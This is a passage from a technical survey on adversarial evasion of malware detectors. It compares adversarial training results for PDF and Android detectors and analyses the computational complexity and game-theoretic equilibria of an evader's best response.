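Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, ran a similar test on Android malware and concluded that feature-space attacks are a poor substitute for real ones. They tested Drebin's linear SVM, a neural network with the same features, and MaMaDroid, which describes the calls between an app's parts. Their feature-space attacks were Tong and colleagues' greedy search, again with λ at 0.005, and a cruder attack that flips features at random until the label changes. As in the PDF study, they ran the real attacks on 40 malicious files for training and 100 for testing.

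Berger and colleagues used four real attacks against the two Drebin detectors. One encodes suspicious calls and strings in the code, one encrypts strings, and the other two change how an app declares its permissions so that the detector does not detect them. They attacked MaMaDroid by moving code from one part of the app to another. The table gives robustness in per cent. The last column shows results for detectors trained on the same real attack used to test them.

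| Detector | Real attack | Before hardening | Trained on greedy search | Trained on random flips | Trained on the real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Encode calls and strings | 65 | 80 | 69 | 90 |
| Drebin | Encrypt strings | 80 | 78 | 85 | 92 |
| Drebin | Hide all permissions | 42 | 53 | 55 | 88 |
| Drebin | Hide some permissions | 47 | 59 | 53 | 84 |
| Neural network | Encode calls and strings | 77 | 74 | 78 | 80 |
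| Neural network | Encrypt strings | 84 | 84 | 83 | 84 |
| Neural network | Hide all permissions | 61 | 50 | 62 | 88 |
| Neural network | Hide some permissions | 59 | 51 | 63 | 81 |
| MaMaDroid | Move code at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| MaMaDroid | Move code using statistics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |

Training on the greedy search gave Drebin moderate protection against three of the four attacks. The same training made the neural network 11 points worse against an evader who hides all permissions. MaMaDroid gained nothing from training on either feature-space attack.

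The rows differ because each edit changes the features differently. Many encrypted strings are not among Drebin's features, so encrypting strings often leaves the vector almost unchanged and gives training little to correct. Permissions have large weights in Drebin, and hiding them turns many important features from 1 to 0 together. MaMaDroid's features are the probabilities that code in one package calls code in another. The probabilities for calls from any one package add up to 1, so moving code lowers some features and raises others. The greedy search changed one feature at a time by 0.01, so the probabilities no longer added up to 1.

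None of the evaders that Berger and colleagues tested reacts to the detector. The permission attack makes the same change whichever classifier it faces, whereas EvadeML keeps searching until it finds a weakness or runs out of rounds. Their tests therefore measured robustness to a few fixed strategies, not to a best response. This makes the failures more telling for the two Drebin detectors, where the greedy search could switch any feature on or off. A detector that held against the best response available with those changes would also hold against any fixed strategy that used them.

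The Android results are closer to Tong and colleagues' results than Berger and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Both studies found that an unrestricted feature-space model gives too little protection to detectors whose features record which components are present. Berger and colleagues did not try fixing any features, so their experiment does not show whether the remedy for PDF files would have helped. The remedy might need changing for Android, because an evader can hide an app's permission requests, which changes the features without removing the permissions the malware needs.

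### Comparing the direction and size of the changes

Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for a more general explanation by running the same kind of test on three tasks: classifying text, detecting the network traffic of botnets (groups of hijacked computers), and detecting Windows malware. They gave each method the same number of training examples. Training on unrealistic examples protected the botnet detector effectively against a realistic attack, but had only a limited benefit for text. For malware, training on gradient-based examples gave little or no protection against AIMED, and generating more of them did not help.

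They then compared the changes that the attacks make to each example. One measure was the cosine similarity between the realistic and the unrealistic change, which shows whether the two attacks push the example in the same direction. The other, which they call *aggressiveness*, is

distance moved by the attack / distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class.

If the nearest such benign file is 8 units from a piece of malware and the attack moves the malware 2 units, the attack's aggressiveness is 0.25. Dividing the distance moved by the distance to a real benign file makes the measure comparable across datasets. In the botnet task, the unrealistic attack moved examples in similar directions to the realistic attack and about as aggressively. In the malware task, it moved them in different directions and a much shorter distance.

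If a detector trains on edits that only add binary features and then faces an evader who only hides them, the training edits and the real edits have no features in common. The training attack changes only entries that were 0 in the original malware, and the real attack changes only entries that were 1, so the cosine similarity between the two changes is exactly zero for every file. More add-only examples won't train the detector on files with hidden permissions. This matters for recent attacks because the one that Scano and colleagues published in 2026 can hide existing features.

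Three tasks are too few to establish the explanation, and Dyrmishi and colleagues developed it after seeing the results it explains. But it agrees with Bostani and colleagues' later finding that robustness in discrete feature spaces depends mainly on whether training and attack involve the same features. To apply it, a detector's owner needs only a small sample of real edited files to check whether the training attack changes the same features in the same direction as the real edits.

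### Training on one real attack

Tong and colleagues also tested the same hardened PDF detectors against five other attacks. Detectors trained on EvadeML had done better against EvadeML itself, but those hardened in feature space did better against the other attacks. This is a reason not to train only on real edits, even for an owner with enough computing time to do so.

MalGAN, which trains a neural network to add features to malware, reduced the robustness of most EvadeML-trained detectors to 0%. Detectors trained in feature space with conserved features fixed had 100% robustness in every case. If the payoff is the evasion rate, an evader facing one of the detectors at 0% could gain at least 96 percentage points by switching from EvadeML to MalGAN, so the pair of strategies that training had reached was far from an equilibrium. Tong and colleagues did not build MalGAN's files, but they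 counted it as a real attack because it only adds features, which an evader can usually do by adding objects to the document.

Two of the other attacks, Mimicry and a stronger version called Mimicry+, make a malicious file resemble chosen benign ones. They apply only to PDFRate. Mimicry+ got most files past the EvadeML-trained PDFRate-R, but the version trained in feature space remained robust. Mimicry+ also exposed weaknesses in the unhardened PDFRate-B, and feature-space training removed them. PDFRate-B is therefore a second content-based detector that gained from feature-space training. The EvadeML test alone could not show this gain because EvadeML had never evaded the unhardened PDFRate-B.

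A custom attack exploited a bug in PDFRate's feature map by writing certain keywords in an equivalent encoding that the software did not recognize. Robustness fell to 30% for the EvadeML-trained PDFRate-R and to 0% for a detector that used only PDFRate-B's conserved features. Both versions of PDFRate trained in feature space still detected every file. Holding the conserved features fixed during training gave PDFRate-B 98% robustness, even though the attack hid those features, because the detector had also learned to use other evidence.

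The structure-based detectors did less well against Reverse Mimicry, which puts a malicious script inside a benign document. This attack defeated most of the EvadeML-trained detectors. It also got a fair number of files past detectors that used only conserved features, because the scripts sat at structural paths that SL2013 and Hidost do not record, and no training method can make a detector use information missing from its features. Training with the conserved features fixed produced more robust detectors, by nearly 20 percentage points for Hidost, but Tong and colleagues suggest that structure-based detectors may be inherently difficult to harden.

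Retraining with EvadeML may have worked poorly because the training examples varied too little. For SL2013, the retraining loop made 10 passes over 40 files, so it added at most 400 edited files, all produced by the same search method. The feature-space search could start from many random points and change any feature, so the detector trained on more varied vectors.

Berger and colleagues found better transfer between real attacks on Android. Training Drebin on the attack that hides all permissions raised its robustness to the random version by 42 percentage points and to encoded calls and strings by 15 points. The first gain is not surprising, because both permission attacks target the same part of the app. Training on one attack can reduce robustness to an attack on a different part. The neural network trained on either of the two code attacks was 7 points less robust to hiding all permissions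 than the original network. The two attacks on MaMaDroid are variants of one idea, and training on either gave the same protection against both.

The verdict therefore depends as much on which attacks are tested as on how the detector is trained. Against EvadeML alone, the two training methods differ little for PDFRate-R, which scores 96% when trained on EvadeML and 100% when trained in feature space. With the custom attack included, the worst score is at most 30% for the detector trained on EvadeML and 100% for the one trained in feature space.

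### PAD leaves the dependencies out

Li and colleagues took the opposite approach to constraints in PAD, their Android detector with a convex second network. Some features change only together, and a graph can represent these links, but they deliberately left the graph out of training. They reasoned that dropping the links only enlarges the set of feature vectors available to the evader, and a detector that resists the best attack in the larger set also resists the best one in the smaller set. They accepted that defending against the extra vectors might reduce accuracy.

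The argument is valid only if the detector resists the best attack in the larger set, and the PDF experiments show that retraining can fall well short of that. PAD also keeps limits on individual features. Its evader can add permissions and other manifest entries but cannot remove them, which resembles fixing the conserved features in a PDF file. Li and colleagues removed some of the model's errors by leaving features that an evader could easily rename, such as package names, out of the feature map. An evader who can hide permissions from the feature map still falls outside PAD's limits.

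Li and colleagues first train PAD's second network to separate ordinary vectors from copies with at least half the entries set to their maximum. They then train both networks on attacks designed to fool both. If the second network classifies a file as normal, PAD uses the malware detector's label. If it classifies the file as unusual, PAD flags the file when the malware detector labels it malicious. When the malware detector labels it benign, PAD returns "not sure" and leaves the file for further analysis.

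The convergence guarantee concerns the search for the worst vector during training. Let J be the evader's payoff, which is the malware detector's loss minus λ times the second network's output. Here λ is the weight on the second network, not the distance penalty in the PDF experiments. Let J₀ be the payoff of the original malware, J_T the payoff after T steps and J* the highest payoff in the relaxed set. The theorem states that

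(J* − J_T) / (J* − J₀) ≤ exp(−(T/d) · (λM − L_f) / (λL_g + L_f)),

where d is the number of features. L_f and L_g limit how quickly the gradients of the malware detector's loss and the second network can change, and M is the least rate at which the second network curves upward. The theorem requires λM to be greater than L_f, so that the second network's curvature outweighs any curvature in the malware detector's loss that would create several peaks.

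With PAD's numbers, the bound is very weak. M cannot exceed L_g, so the last fraction is always less than 1. PAD uses 10,000 features, and Li and colleagues ran the same kind of attack for 100 steps in their tests. Even if the fraction were 1, the right-hand side would be exp(−0.01), or about 0.99, so the theorem would guarantee only that the search closes about 1% of the gap between the original malware and the best relaxed vector. Guaranteeing that it closes half the gap would take almost 7,000 steps. The actual search may do much better, but the theorem does not establish this.

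It is also unclear whether the trained networks meet the theorem's condition. Li and colleagues measured the curvature of the payoff on 100 random examples from each of two app collections. On Malscan, the more recent collection, the payoff still curved upward in some directions, so it was not concave at the points they measured.

A second theorem covers the training of the malware detector. Over N rounds of training, the average gradient size of the detector's worst-case loss falls in proportion to 1/√N, down to a floor set by the error in the inner search. A small gradient means that small changes to the parameters no longer reduce this loss much, but the detector may not have reached the lowest possible worst-case loss, and the theorem sets no limit on the evasion rate. Both theorems concern relaxed vectors, so neither establishes how well the detector will do against working apps.

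The experiments provide better evidence. Li and colleagues turned the feature vectors from three attacks into edited apps and scanned them with PAD and several commercial products. PAD did about as well as Microsoft's scanner, better than those of McAfee, Symantec and Comodo, and worse than Avira and ESET-NOD32. PAD was at a disadvantage because the attacks used knowledge of its features but not of the commercial scanners' features. Some edits damaged the apps. Of 100 apps from the older Drebin collection, 80 passed an automated test of behaviour before editing, and 65 to 68 passed afterwards.

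PAD resisted two of the three attacks well but was much weaker against Mimicry. This version of Mimicry imitates 30 benign apps in turn and keeps the most successful result. It needs no gradients and only queries the detector. PAD had shown the same weakness in feature space on Malscan, where Mimicry evaded it 46% of the time and the strongest gradient attack that Li and colleagues tried succeeded only about 17% of the time. On the Drebin collection, heavier training against attacks reduced Mimicry's evasion rate from 26% to 15%, but it also cut the F-measure on unedited apps from 90% to 78%. The gradient attack that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi published in 2025 evades PAD far more often than any of these.

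Li and colleagues also report that, in preliminary experiments with their reduced set of Drebin features, side effects did not noticeably weaken the attacks. They give no figures, but the claim agrees with Scano and colleagues' rerun of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, in which the edited apps evaded Drebin despite many side effects. The claim doesn't answer the question Tong and colleagues asked, however, because side effects that don't stop an attack may still move the file to a part of the feature space that training never covered.

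### What decides whether the training transfers

The PDF experiments come closest to separating the causes, because Tong and colleagues used the same search, retraining loop and 100 test files for all four detectors. Hidost and PDFRate-R both started at 2% robustness. After feature-space training, EvadeML still succeeded on 30 files against Hidost but on none against PDFRate-R, so the type of feature made a large difference. Holding 7 of Hidost's 961 features fixed in the modelled attack eliminated those evasions. The modelled constraints can therefore matter as much as the feature map, even when they affect less than 1% of the features.

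The Android results show the limits of that remedy. Holding a feature fixed helps if real edits leave it unchanged, but an owner who fixes permissions because the malware needs them will be unprepared for an evader who can hide them from the detector. The owner therefore has to check the constraints against both what the malware needs to run and how evaders can change the feature map's output.

Even with a well-chosen model, the owner has to test the detector on attacks that did not guide its training, because each attack gives only a lower bound on the best evasion rate. The PDF detectors with fixed features held up against most of the other attacks that Tong and colleagues tried, so the evidence for them is stronger than the evidence for detectors trained on EvadeML alone. But it covers only six attacks on one file format, and none of the five additional attacks searched for each hardened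 detector's weaknesses as persistently as EvadeML did.

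## Finding the evader's best response among discrete edits

Every method of computing an equilibrium must find or approximate the evader's best response. How hard that response is to find depends on the detector, whether the edits affect one another, and what limits the evader.

### Sorting the weights

When the detector is linear and the evader can make up to k independent, add-only edits, the evader can find its best response by sorting the available features by weight. Each added feature changes the score by its own weight, whatever else the evader adds, so the best response is to add the k features with the most negative weights, or all the features with negative weights if there are fewer than k.

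In the earlier example, where a file scores 4 and lacks calls with weights −3, −2, −1 and +1, the sorted list also shows that the file needs at least two added calls to evade the detector, since adding only the first leaves the score at 1. A computer can sort all 22,761 API calls in Al-Dujaili and colleagues' collection in a fraction of a second.

If features were real-valued, the answer would be even simpler. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) shows that the lowest-cost way past a linear classifier would then be to change only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost. This answer is wrong for programs. In the example, the evader would add one and a third copies of the first call, but a program can't include a third of a call.

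Sorting stops working when edits differ in size. Suppose a file scores 8 and the evader can add at most 10 kilobytes. Edit A lowers the score by 7 and takes 6 kilobytes, while B and C each lower it by 5 and take 5 kilobytes. A lowers the score most per kilobyte, but it leaves no room for B or C, so the score only falls to 1. B and C together bring it to −2. Choosing the best set of edits is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general but manageable when the budget is a modest whole number. A program can go through the edits one at a time, updating a table of the lowest score achievable with each number of kilobytes.

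### Dependencies and a limit together

Real edits often require other edits. For example, a call may need a library that the program doesn't yet include. Suppose the detector is still linear and the evader can add at most k libraries, which don't themselves affect the score. Each available call needs two particular libraries and lowers the score by 1, and the evader can add every call whose libraries are present.

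In graph form, each library is a vertex and each call is an edge joining the two libraries it needs. Adding a set of k libraries lowers the score by the number of edges inside that set, so the evader wants the k vertices with the most edges between them. This is the *densest k-subgraph* problem. Conversely, any graph can be converted into libraries and calls, so a fast method for finding the evader's best response would also solve densest k-subgraph, which is NP-hard. No known efficient algorithm guarantees even a fixed fraction of the optimum for every graph.

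Starting with the library that takes part in the most calls can fail. In a small example, a file scores 2.5, the evader can choose k = 3 libraries, and each call those libraries unlock lowers the score by 1. Libraries A, B and C have a call for each pair, and library D has a call with each of E, F and G. D takes part in the most calls, but D and two of its partners unlock only two, which leaves a score of 0.5. A, B and C unlock three, which lowers the score to −0.5, so the file evades detection.

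The problem remains hard when calls also count against the limit. If the evader can make at most k + k(k − 1)/2 additions in total, adding k(k − 1)/2 calls leaves room for at most k libraries. The evader can therefore add that many calls only if some k libraries have a call for every pair. Finding such a group is the clique problem, which is also NP-hard.

Neither the limit nor the dependencies alone make the problem hard. With a limit and no dependencies, the evader can sort the edits by weight. With dependencies of this kind and no limit, a minimum-cut algorithm quickly finds the set of edits with the lowest total weight that includes everything its members require. The hardness results also describe the worst case, and a particular program may have so few useful libraries that the evader can practically try every combination.

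### An evader who sees only labels

Sorting also requires knowing the weights. Lowd and Meek study an evader who doesn't know them but can submit any feature vector and see its label. With binary features, even finding out which features matter can be hard. Suppose three features have weights 3, 5 and 9, a fourth has weight 0.5, and the detector flags any total above 8. The fourth feature matters because a file with the first two scores exactly 8, and adding the fourth raises the score to 8.5. If the threshold is 10, the fourth feature never changes a label, because no combination of the first three totals between 9.5 and 10. Finding such a combination is a form of the subset-sum problem, so deciding whether a feature matters is NP-complete. A proposed combination is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

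The evader can still evade with close to the fewest possible changes without learning all the weights. Lowd and Meek's search starts from any vector that the detector labels benign and compares it with the original malware. It undoes single changes, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the label stays benign. When no such step is left, the number of changes is at most twice the minimum. If a vector with fewer than half as many changes also evaded, one of its changes would help evasion more than some pair of the current changes combined, and the search would have found that swap. The proof assumes that every change counts equally.

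Lowd and Meek tested the search on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 messages. The median result was within 17% of the optimal cost, and the worst was 50% above it. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs for one filter and 27.6% for the other in which the search never found a word that mattered. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median run against the harder filter needed 261,000 queries, and the longest needed about 6.5 million. A malware writer who has to build a working program for each query could seldom make that many.

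The factor-of-two guarantee would also hold for an evader who adds independent features, if the evader starts from a version of the malware that evades detection and that they can build. The guarantee does not cover edits that depend on each other, since the evader may be unable to undo one change alone.

Equal costs are themselves doubtful. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, point out that a spammer can write "cash" for "money" and that many Unix commands have substitutes. They put interchangeable features in a class and define the evader's cost as

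c(x′, x) = Σᵢ min aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᵢ|,

where x is the original vector, x′ the edited one and aᵢ the importance of feature i. For each i, the minimum runs over the features j in i's class that the evader has changed. If the evader removes one feature and adds another from the same class, both terms are zero, whereas a cost based on distance would count two changes. In tests on the Enron email collection, substitution made evasion much cheaper, and more so with larger classes.

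Li and Vorobeychik adapt Lowd and Meek's search to this cost. Their evader also has a cost budget and sends the original file if the search finds no evasion within it. A search that is accurate to within a factor of two can therefore get the evader's response wrong. If evasion takes at least 6 edits and the budget is 10, the search may return an evasion with 12 edits, and the modeled evader then sends the original file even though an evasion within the budget exists.

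### Exact answers for tree ensembles

Many practical classifiers are ensembles of decision trees. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to single features until it reaches a leaf that holds a number, and the sign of the sum of these numbers across all trees gives the label. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) prove that deciding whether any vector gets a chosen label from such an ensemble is NP-complete, even if the evader may change every feature.

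Kantchelian and colleagues start their proof from 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. Each clause in the problem lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. They turn each clause into a tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and minus the number of clauses if it fails. With 13 clauses, a single failure brings the total to 12 − 13 = −1, so the total is positive only if every clause holds. If a positive total means benign, an evader who could always find an evading vector when one exists could solve any 3-SAT problem. Restricting the evader to adding features doesn't make the problem easier when the malware starts with all the relevant features absent, since the evader can still reach every assignment.

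Kantchelian and colleagues nevertheless solve the problem exactly for ordinary ensembles. They write it as a *mixed-integer linear program*, which has a linear objective and linear constraints but requires some variables to be whole numbers. Binary variables record the answers to the questions in the trees, and other variables mark the leaf that the file reaches in each tree. Constraints make the marked leaves agree with the answers and require the ensemble's total score to fall on the evading side. The program minimizes the number of changed features, or another measure of distance.

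Linear constraints can also express links between features. In the earlier example, no working program can contain the second API call without the third, so the constraint is x₂ ≤ x₃. Each such constraint brings the feature-space model closer to the realizable set, but analysts can write constraints only for the links they know about.

Solvers for these programs typically use *branch and bound*. They first let the whole-number variables take fractional values and use the result as a bound on how good any solution can be, rather than rounding it to get a solution. They then fix one variable at 0 and at 1, solve both versions, and continue, dropping any branch whose bound is no better than a solution already found. If the solver stops early, the difference between its best solution and the remaining bound limits how far that solution can be from the best possible one.

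Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten 2s and 6s, whose pixels can vary independently, so the results are weak evidence about programs. The solver found optimal evasions for an ensemble of 1,000 trees and another of 80. They then trained a hardened version of the larger ensemble, fitting each new tree to images with up to 28 of their 784 pixels changed. The solver had not finished on this version after a day on a six-core machine, so they started it from the result of a faster greedy search, gave it an hour per problem, and reported the best solution it found.

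The hardened ensemble ranked as the most robust model tested, measured by the number of changed pixels. But an unfinished search gives only an upper bound on the true minimum, so part of the apparent gain could come from the solver's difficulty in finding smaller edits.

### When greedy search has a guarantee

Greedy search makes the single best edit, then the best edit given the first, and so on up to the limit. Let f(S) be the largest drop in the score that the evader can get from the edits in S. It never falls as S grows, because the evader can leave edits unused. The function is *submodular* if returns diminish:

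f(X ∪ {a}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {a}) − f(Y)

for every set X contained in Y and every edit a outside Y. An edit then never helps more after other edits than it did before them.

Under a limit of k edits, greedy search on such a function achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible drop. Whenever greedy search is short of the best drop, adding all k edits of the best set would close the remaining gap. Because returns diminish, at least one of those edits would close at least 1/k of the gap on its own, and greedy search picks an edit at least that good. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

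The guarantee limits how far greedy search can fall short of the best drop in score, but it doesn't ensure that the label changes. If a file scores 4 and the best drop is 5, greedy search might lower the score by only 3.2 and leave the file detected. The guarantee is more useful to the detector's owner, because a failed greedy search can prove that no set of k edits evades detection. If greedy search lowers the score of the same file by only 2, no set of k edits can lower it by more than 2/0.632, or about 3.2, so the file will still be detected.

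Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, prove that two kinds of neural network meet the condition. The first is a convolutional network that reads non-overlapping windows of words, keeps each filter's strongest response and adds the responses with non-negative weights. For this network, the proof covers only word replacements that don't lower any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network, which reads words in order and updates an internal state. Its state must be a single number, two of its weights must be positive, and its activation function must be concave and never decrease.

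Deep malware detectors usually don't meet these conditions. Their layers have many units and both positive and negative weights, and the commonly used ReLU is convex. Like the first network, MalConv applies convolution and then pooling, but its later weights can be negative, and changing bytes can raise one filter's response while lowering another's.

Take a detector with the score

1 − 2 max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1) − 0.1u₃

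and an evader who may make two of the three edits. The first two edits do nothing alone but lower the score by 2 together. Greedy search starts with the third, which lowers the score by 0.1, and the one edit it has left then achieves nothing. It ends with 5% of the best drop and the detector flags the file, although an evading pair exists. The libraries have the same property, since no call becomes available until two of them are present.

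When the evader's payoff is convex, the usual relaxation is exact, but finding the best response can still be hard because the payoff may have many local maxima. Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best k changes is NP-hard even for some convex classifiers.

Lei and colleagues compared three searches on a convolutional text classifier, allowing each to replace up to 20% of the words. The first greedily replaces one word at a time. The second replaces the network with its linear approximation at the original text, so the best edits can again be found by sorting. The third repeatedly uses the gradient to choose five words and tries combinations of replacements for them. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

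| Texts | Greedy, one word at a time | Linear approximation | Five words together |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 28.4 | 12.8 | 45.4 |
| TREC 2007 email | 24.9 | 3.4 | 45.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 45.0 | 9.1 | 55.9 |

Trying words together also took only about a quarter as long as ordinary greedy search. The advantage may come partly from interactions between words. But the classifier randomly switched off 5% of its units during the test, and Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise hid the small gains from single words.

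### Searching over working programs

Other methods edit actual programs and use the detector's outputs to guide later edits. They need no feature-space model, so a successful edit gives an actual evading program, provided the program still works. If the search fails, an evading program may still exist, because these methods give no bound on what they missed.

EvadeML's repeated selection among random variants is one such method, called genetic search. Another is reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to pick the next edit based on the file's current state and rewards it when the file evades detection. In principle, such a policy can learn that one edit helps only after another, but this requires many more trials.

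*MAB-Malware* (2020) simplifies the problem by treating it as a *multi-armed bandit*, in which each type of edit is like a slot machine with unknown odds. The method uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each edit type's success rate, draws a value from each distribution and tries the type with the highest draw. Types that have been tried only a few times have wide distributions, so the search still tries them occasionally. After a success, a second stage removes edits one by one and keeps only those necessary for evasion. This helps assign the reward to the edits responsible, as *Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining* (2021) explains.

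The bandit model has no state. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) notes that the model assumes the edits are independent, so that neither their order nor their interactions matter. The search may still find two edits by chance that work only as a pair, but it records a success rate for each edit and not for the pair. It also stops when it reaches a preset budget, even if a better combination remains.

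The choice of search rule, like the choice of rounding rule, can substantially change the measured evasion rate. *Dissecting Malware in the Wild* (2021) ran MAB-Malware for 4,500 iterations on the same set of samples with two sampling rules. Thompson sampling produced almost twice as many evasive files as UCB1, a simpler rule.

### Edit sets that nobody can list

All these searches choose from a predefined list of edits. A programmer rewriting a routine or a language model proposing new code has no such list. The set of possible programs is then infinite unless their length is limited, and because program equivalence is undecidable, no general procedure can determine exactly which rewrites preserve the original program's behavior.

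A best response may still exist when the edit set is open-ended. A detector with m binary features can distinguish at most 2^m vectors, even if the evader can produce infinitely many programs. If editing doesn't reduce the evader's payoff, one of the reachable vectors has the highest payoff. But the analyst lacks the constraints describing the reachable vectors that an integer program requires, and the list of candidates that greedy search requires at each step.

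Sampling can support a weaker claim. Suppose a language model proposes 1,000 rewrites independently, from the same distribution, and all of them fail. With 95% confidence, its chance of success per attempt is then below about 0.3%. At that rate, an evader who made 10,000 attempts could still expect about 30 successes. The bound also does not apply to a different model, a skilled programmer, or a search that learns from earlier failures, so it cannot establish which available edit is best, as an equilibrium requires.

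### From search error to equilibrium error

Suppose the evader's search always comes within ε_E of the best payoff, and the detector's training comes within ε_D of its best payoff against a fixed evader. Adding up the gains that the two searches find gives a measured exploitability, and

true exploitability ≤ measured exploitability + ε_D + ε_E.

If neither search finds an improvement, the players are at an *approximate equilibrium*, where the evader can gain at most ε_E by switching and the detector at most ε_D. Without a value for ε_E, there is no known limit on the evader's gain, so a search that finds nothing doesn't establish even an approximate equilibrium.

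For evasion rates, ε_E is the share of files that could evade the detector but that the search failed to get past it. Suppose a search gets 200 of 1,000 files past a detector. An exact solver proves that 650 others cannot evade under the model and runs out of time on the remaining 150. The true evasion rate under the model is then between 20% and 35%, so ε_E is at most 0.15. Without the solver's proofs, the rate could be from 20% to 100%.

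In large games, researchers often have to do without such proofs. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) models a network's defender and an intruder who both have too many combinations of actions to search exhaustively. It uses reinforcement learning to look for better responses. Each improvement is real, but a better strategy may still exist when the learner stops finding them. Li and Vorobeychik raise the same concern in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018) about hardening a classifier with a heuristic attack, which can be weaker than the evader's best attack. They restart their greedy search from random points. A few restarts were usually enough in their tests, though in general the number needed can grow exponentially.

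In a zero-sum game where the detector commits first, the owner needs an error bound only for the detector it chooses. Let L(θ) be the true worst-case loss of a detector with parameters θ, and L̂(θ) the loss that the search finds, which is never higher. Suppose training finds the θ̂ with the lowest L̂, and the search error at θ̂ is at most ε. If θ* is the best detector, then

L(θ̂) ≤ L̂(θ̂) + ε ≤ L̂(θ*) + ε ≤ L(θ*) + ε.

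The chosen detector is therefore within ε of the best one, no matter how badly the search did on the others. In Kantchelian and colleagues' experiment, the solver handled the ordinary ensembles but stalled on the hardened one, which suggests that this bound may be hardest to get where the owner needs it.

When the game is not zero-sum, a small error in the evader's payoff can lead to a large error in the detector's loss. Suppose evasion is worth 1 to the evader and the necessary edit reduces the evader's payoff by 0.99. The evader nets 0.01 by editing and 0 by leaving the file alone, so a search accurate to within 0.01 may report that the evader leaves the file alone. The detector's owner then expects to catch the file, but the real evader edits it and avoids detection.

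## Stackelberg solutions when the evader's reply is discrete

As the detector changes, the evader's best edit can jump from one program to another. In a zero-sum game, a detector that commits first still has an optimal choice. Let Sᵢ be the finite set of vectors the evader can reach from malware file i, ℓ(θ, z) the detector's loss on vector z, and B(θ) its loss on benign files. The detector minimizes

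L(θ) = B(θ) + Σᵢ max { ℓ(θ, z) : z ∈ Sᵢ }.

Where the evader switches edits, the old and new edits give the detector the same loss, so L has a kink there but no jump. L therefore still has a minimum on a closed and bounded set of parameters.

If the game is not zero-sum, two edits that tie for the evader may give the detector different losses. The detector's loss can then jump at the point where the evader switches edits, and whether an optimum exists depends on how the evader breaks the tie.

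### A one-parameter example

The earlier game with one malware file, one benign file and one API call had no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. The detector chose a weight w from −2 to 0, and its cost was the sum of the logistic loss on the benign file, twice the logistic loss on the malware, and w²/20. If the detector commits first, its cost depends on w as follows.

| Weight w | Evader's reply | Detector's cost |
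|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves the call out | 1.940 |
| −0.50 | Leaves the call out | 1.613 |
| −0.77 | Leaves the call out | 1.471 |
| about −0.773 | Tie | 1.470 without the call, 2.015 with it |
| −0.80 | Adds the call | 2.026 |
| −2 | Adds the call | 3.140 |

Lowering w makes the benign file look more benign, so the cost falls until the evader starts adding the call. If the evader leaves the call out at the tie, the detector's optimum is the switching point, with a cost of 1.470. If the evader adds the call there, the cost at the switching point is 2.015 and no optimum exists. The detector can then get arbitrarily close to 1.470 by choosing w slightly above the switching point, but can't reach it, so 1.470 is only an *infimum*. In practice, the detector can choose w = −0.77, which gives a cost of 1.471 however the evader breaks ties.

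The continuous relaxation gives a worse commitment. If the evader could add any fraction of the call, the detector would choose a weight of about −0.65 and expect a loss of 1.70. The real evader adds nothing at that weight, so the actual loss is 1.53, which is lower than expected but higher than the detector could achieve. Committing to −0.91, the weight from the relaxed game's Nash equilibrium, would give a loss of 2.08, because the real evader would add the whole call.

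The same reasoning works for any finite set of edits. For each combination of replies, the parameters that make it a best response form a closed set, because they satisfy "at least as good as" inequalities between continuous functions. The detector's loss has a minimum on each nonempty set, and the smallest of these minima is the optimum when the evader breaks ties in the detector's favour. If the evader breaks ties against the detector, the sets can lose the boundary points where the minimum lies, so an optimum may not exist. A loss that only counts errors on a fixed collection of files always has a minimum, because it takes finitely many values.

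Researchers make different assumptions about how the follower breaks ties. Yu, Vorobeychik and Alfeld (2018), in *Adversarial Classification on Social Networks*, use a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. Benfield and colleagues (2024) assume that an evader breaks ties against the defender. They consider it reasonable to assume that ties favour the leader when the follower means no harm, as when the follower is a learner training on data that an attacker has already corrupted.

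The choice between tied edits matters most when no small change to the detector can break the tie. Suppose an evader cares only about getting past the threshold, and two edits that take equal effort both succeed, one barely and the other by a wide margin. The edits stay tied across a range of detectors, but a detector with a logistic loss incurs a much larger loss on the second.

### Adding edits only when they matter

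Bilevel programs are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear, and whole-number edits can make them harder. The owner wants to know whether there is a detector that keeps the loss below c for every edit. A proposed answer to an NP problem is easy to check, but here checking even one detector can require ruling out an enormous number of edits. Problems of this form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, and bilevel programs with whole-number choices at both levels are among the hardest in that class.

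But discrete edits don't always make the detector's problem hard. If the detector is linear, its loss on any fixed vector is convex in the weights. In a zero-sum game, L is also convex because the maximum of convex functions is convex. If the evader can find its best reply by sorting the weights, standard methods can find the optimal commitment efficiently.

In other cases, the main tool is *constraint generation*. It rewrites the zero-sum problem as

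minimize B(θ) + Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to tᵢ ≥ ℓ(θ, z) for every i and every z in Sᵢ.

Each possible edited file has its own constraint, and there are far too many to write down. The method starts with a few constraints, finds the best θ for those, and computes the evader's best reply to that θ. If the reply violates a missing constraint, the method adds that constraint and solves again.

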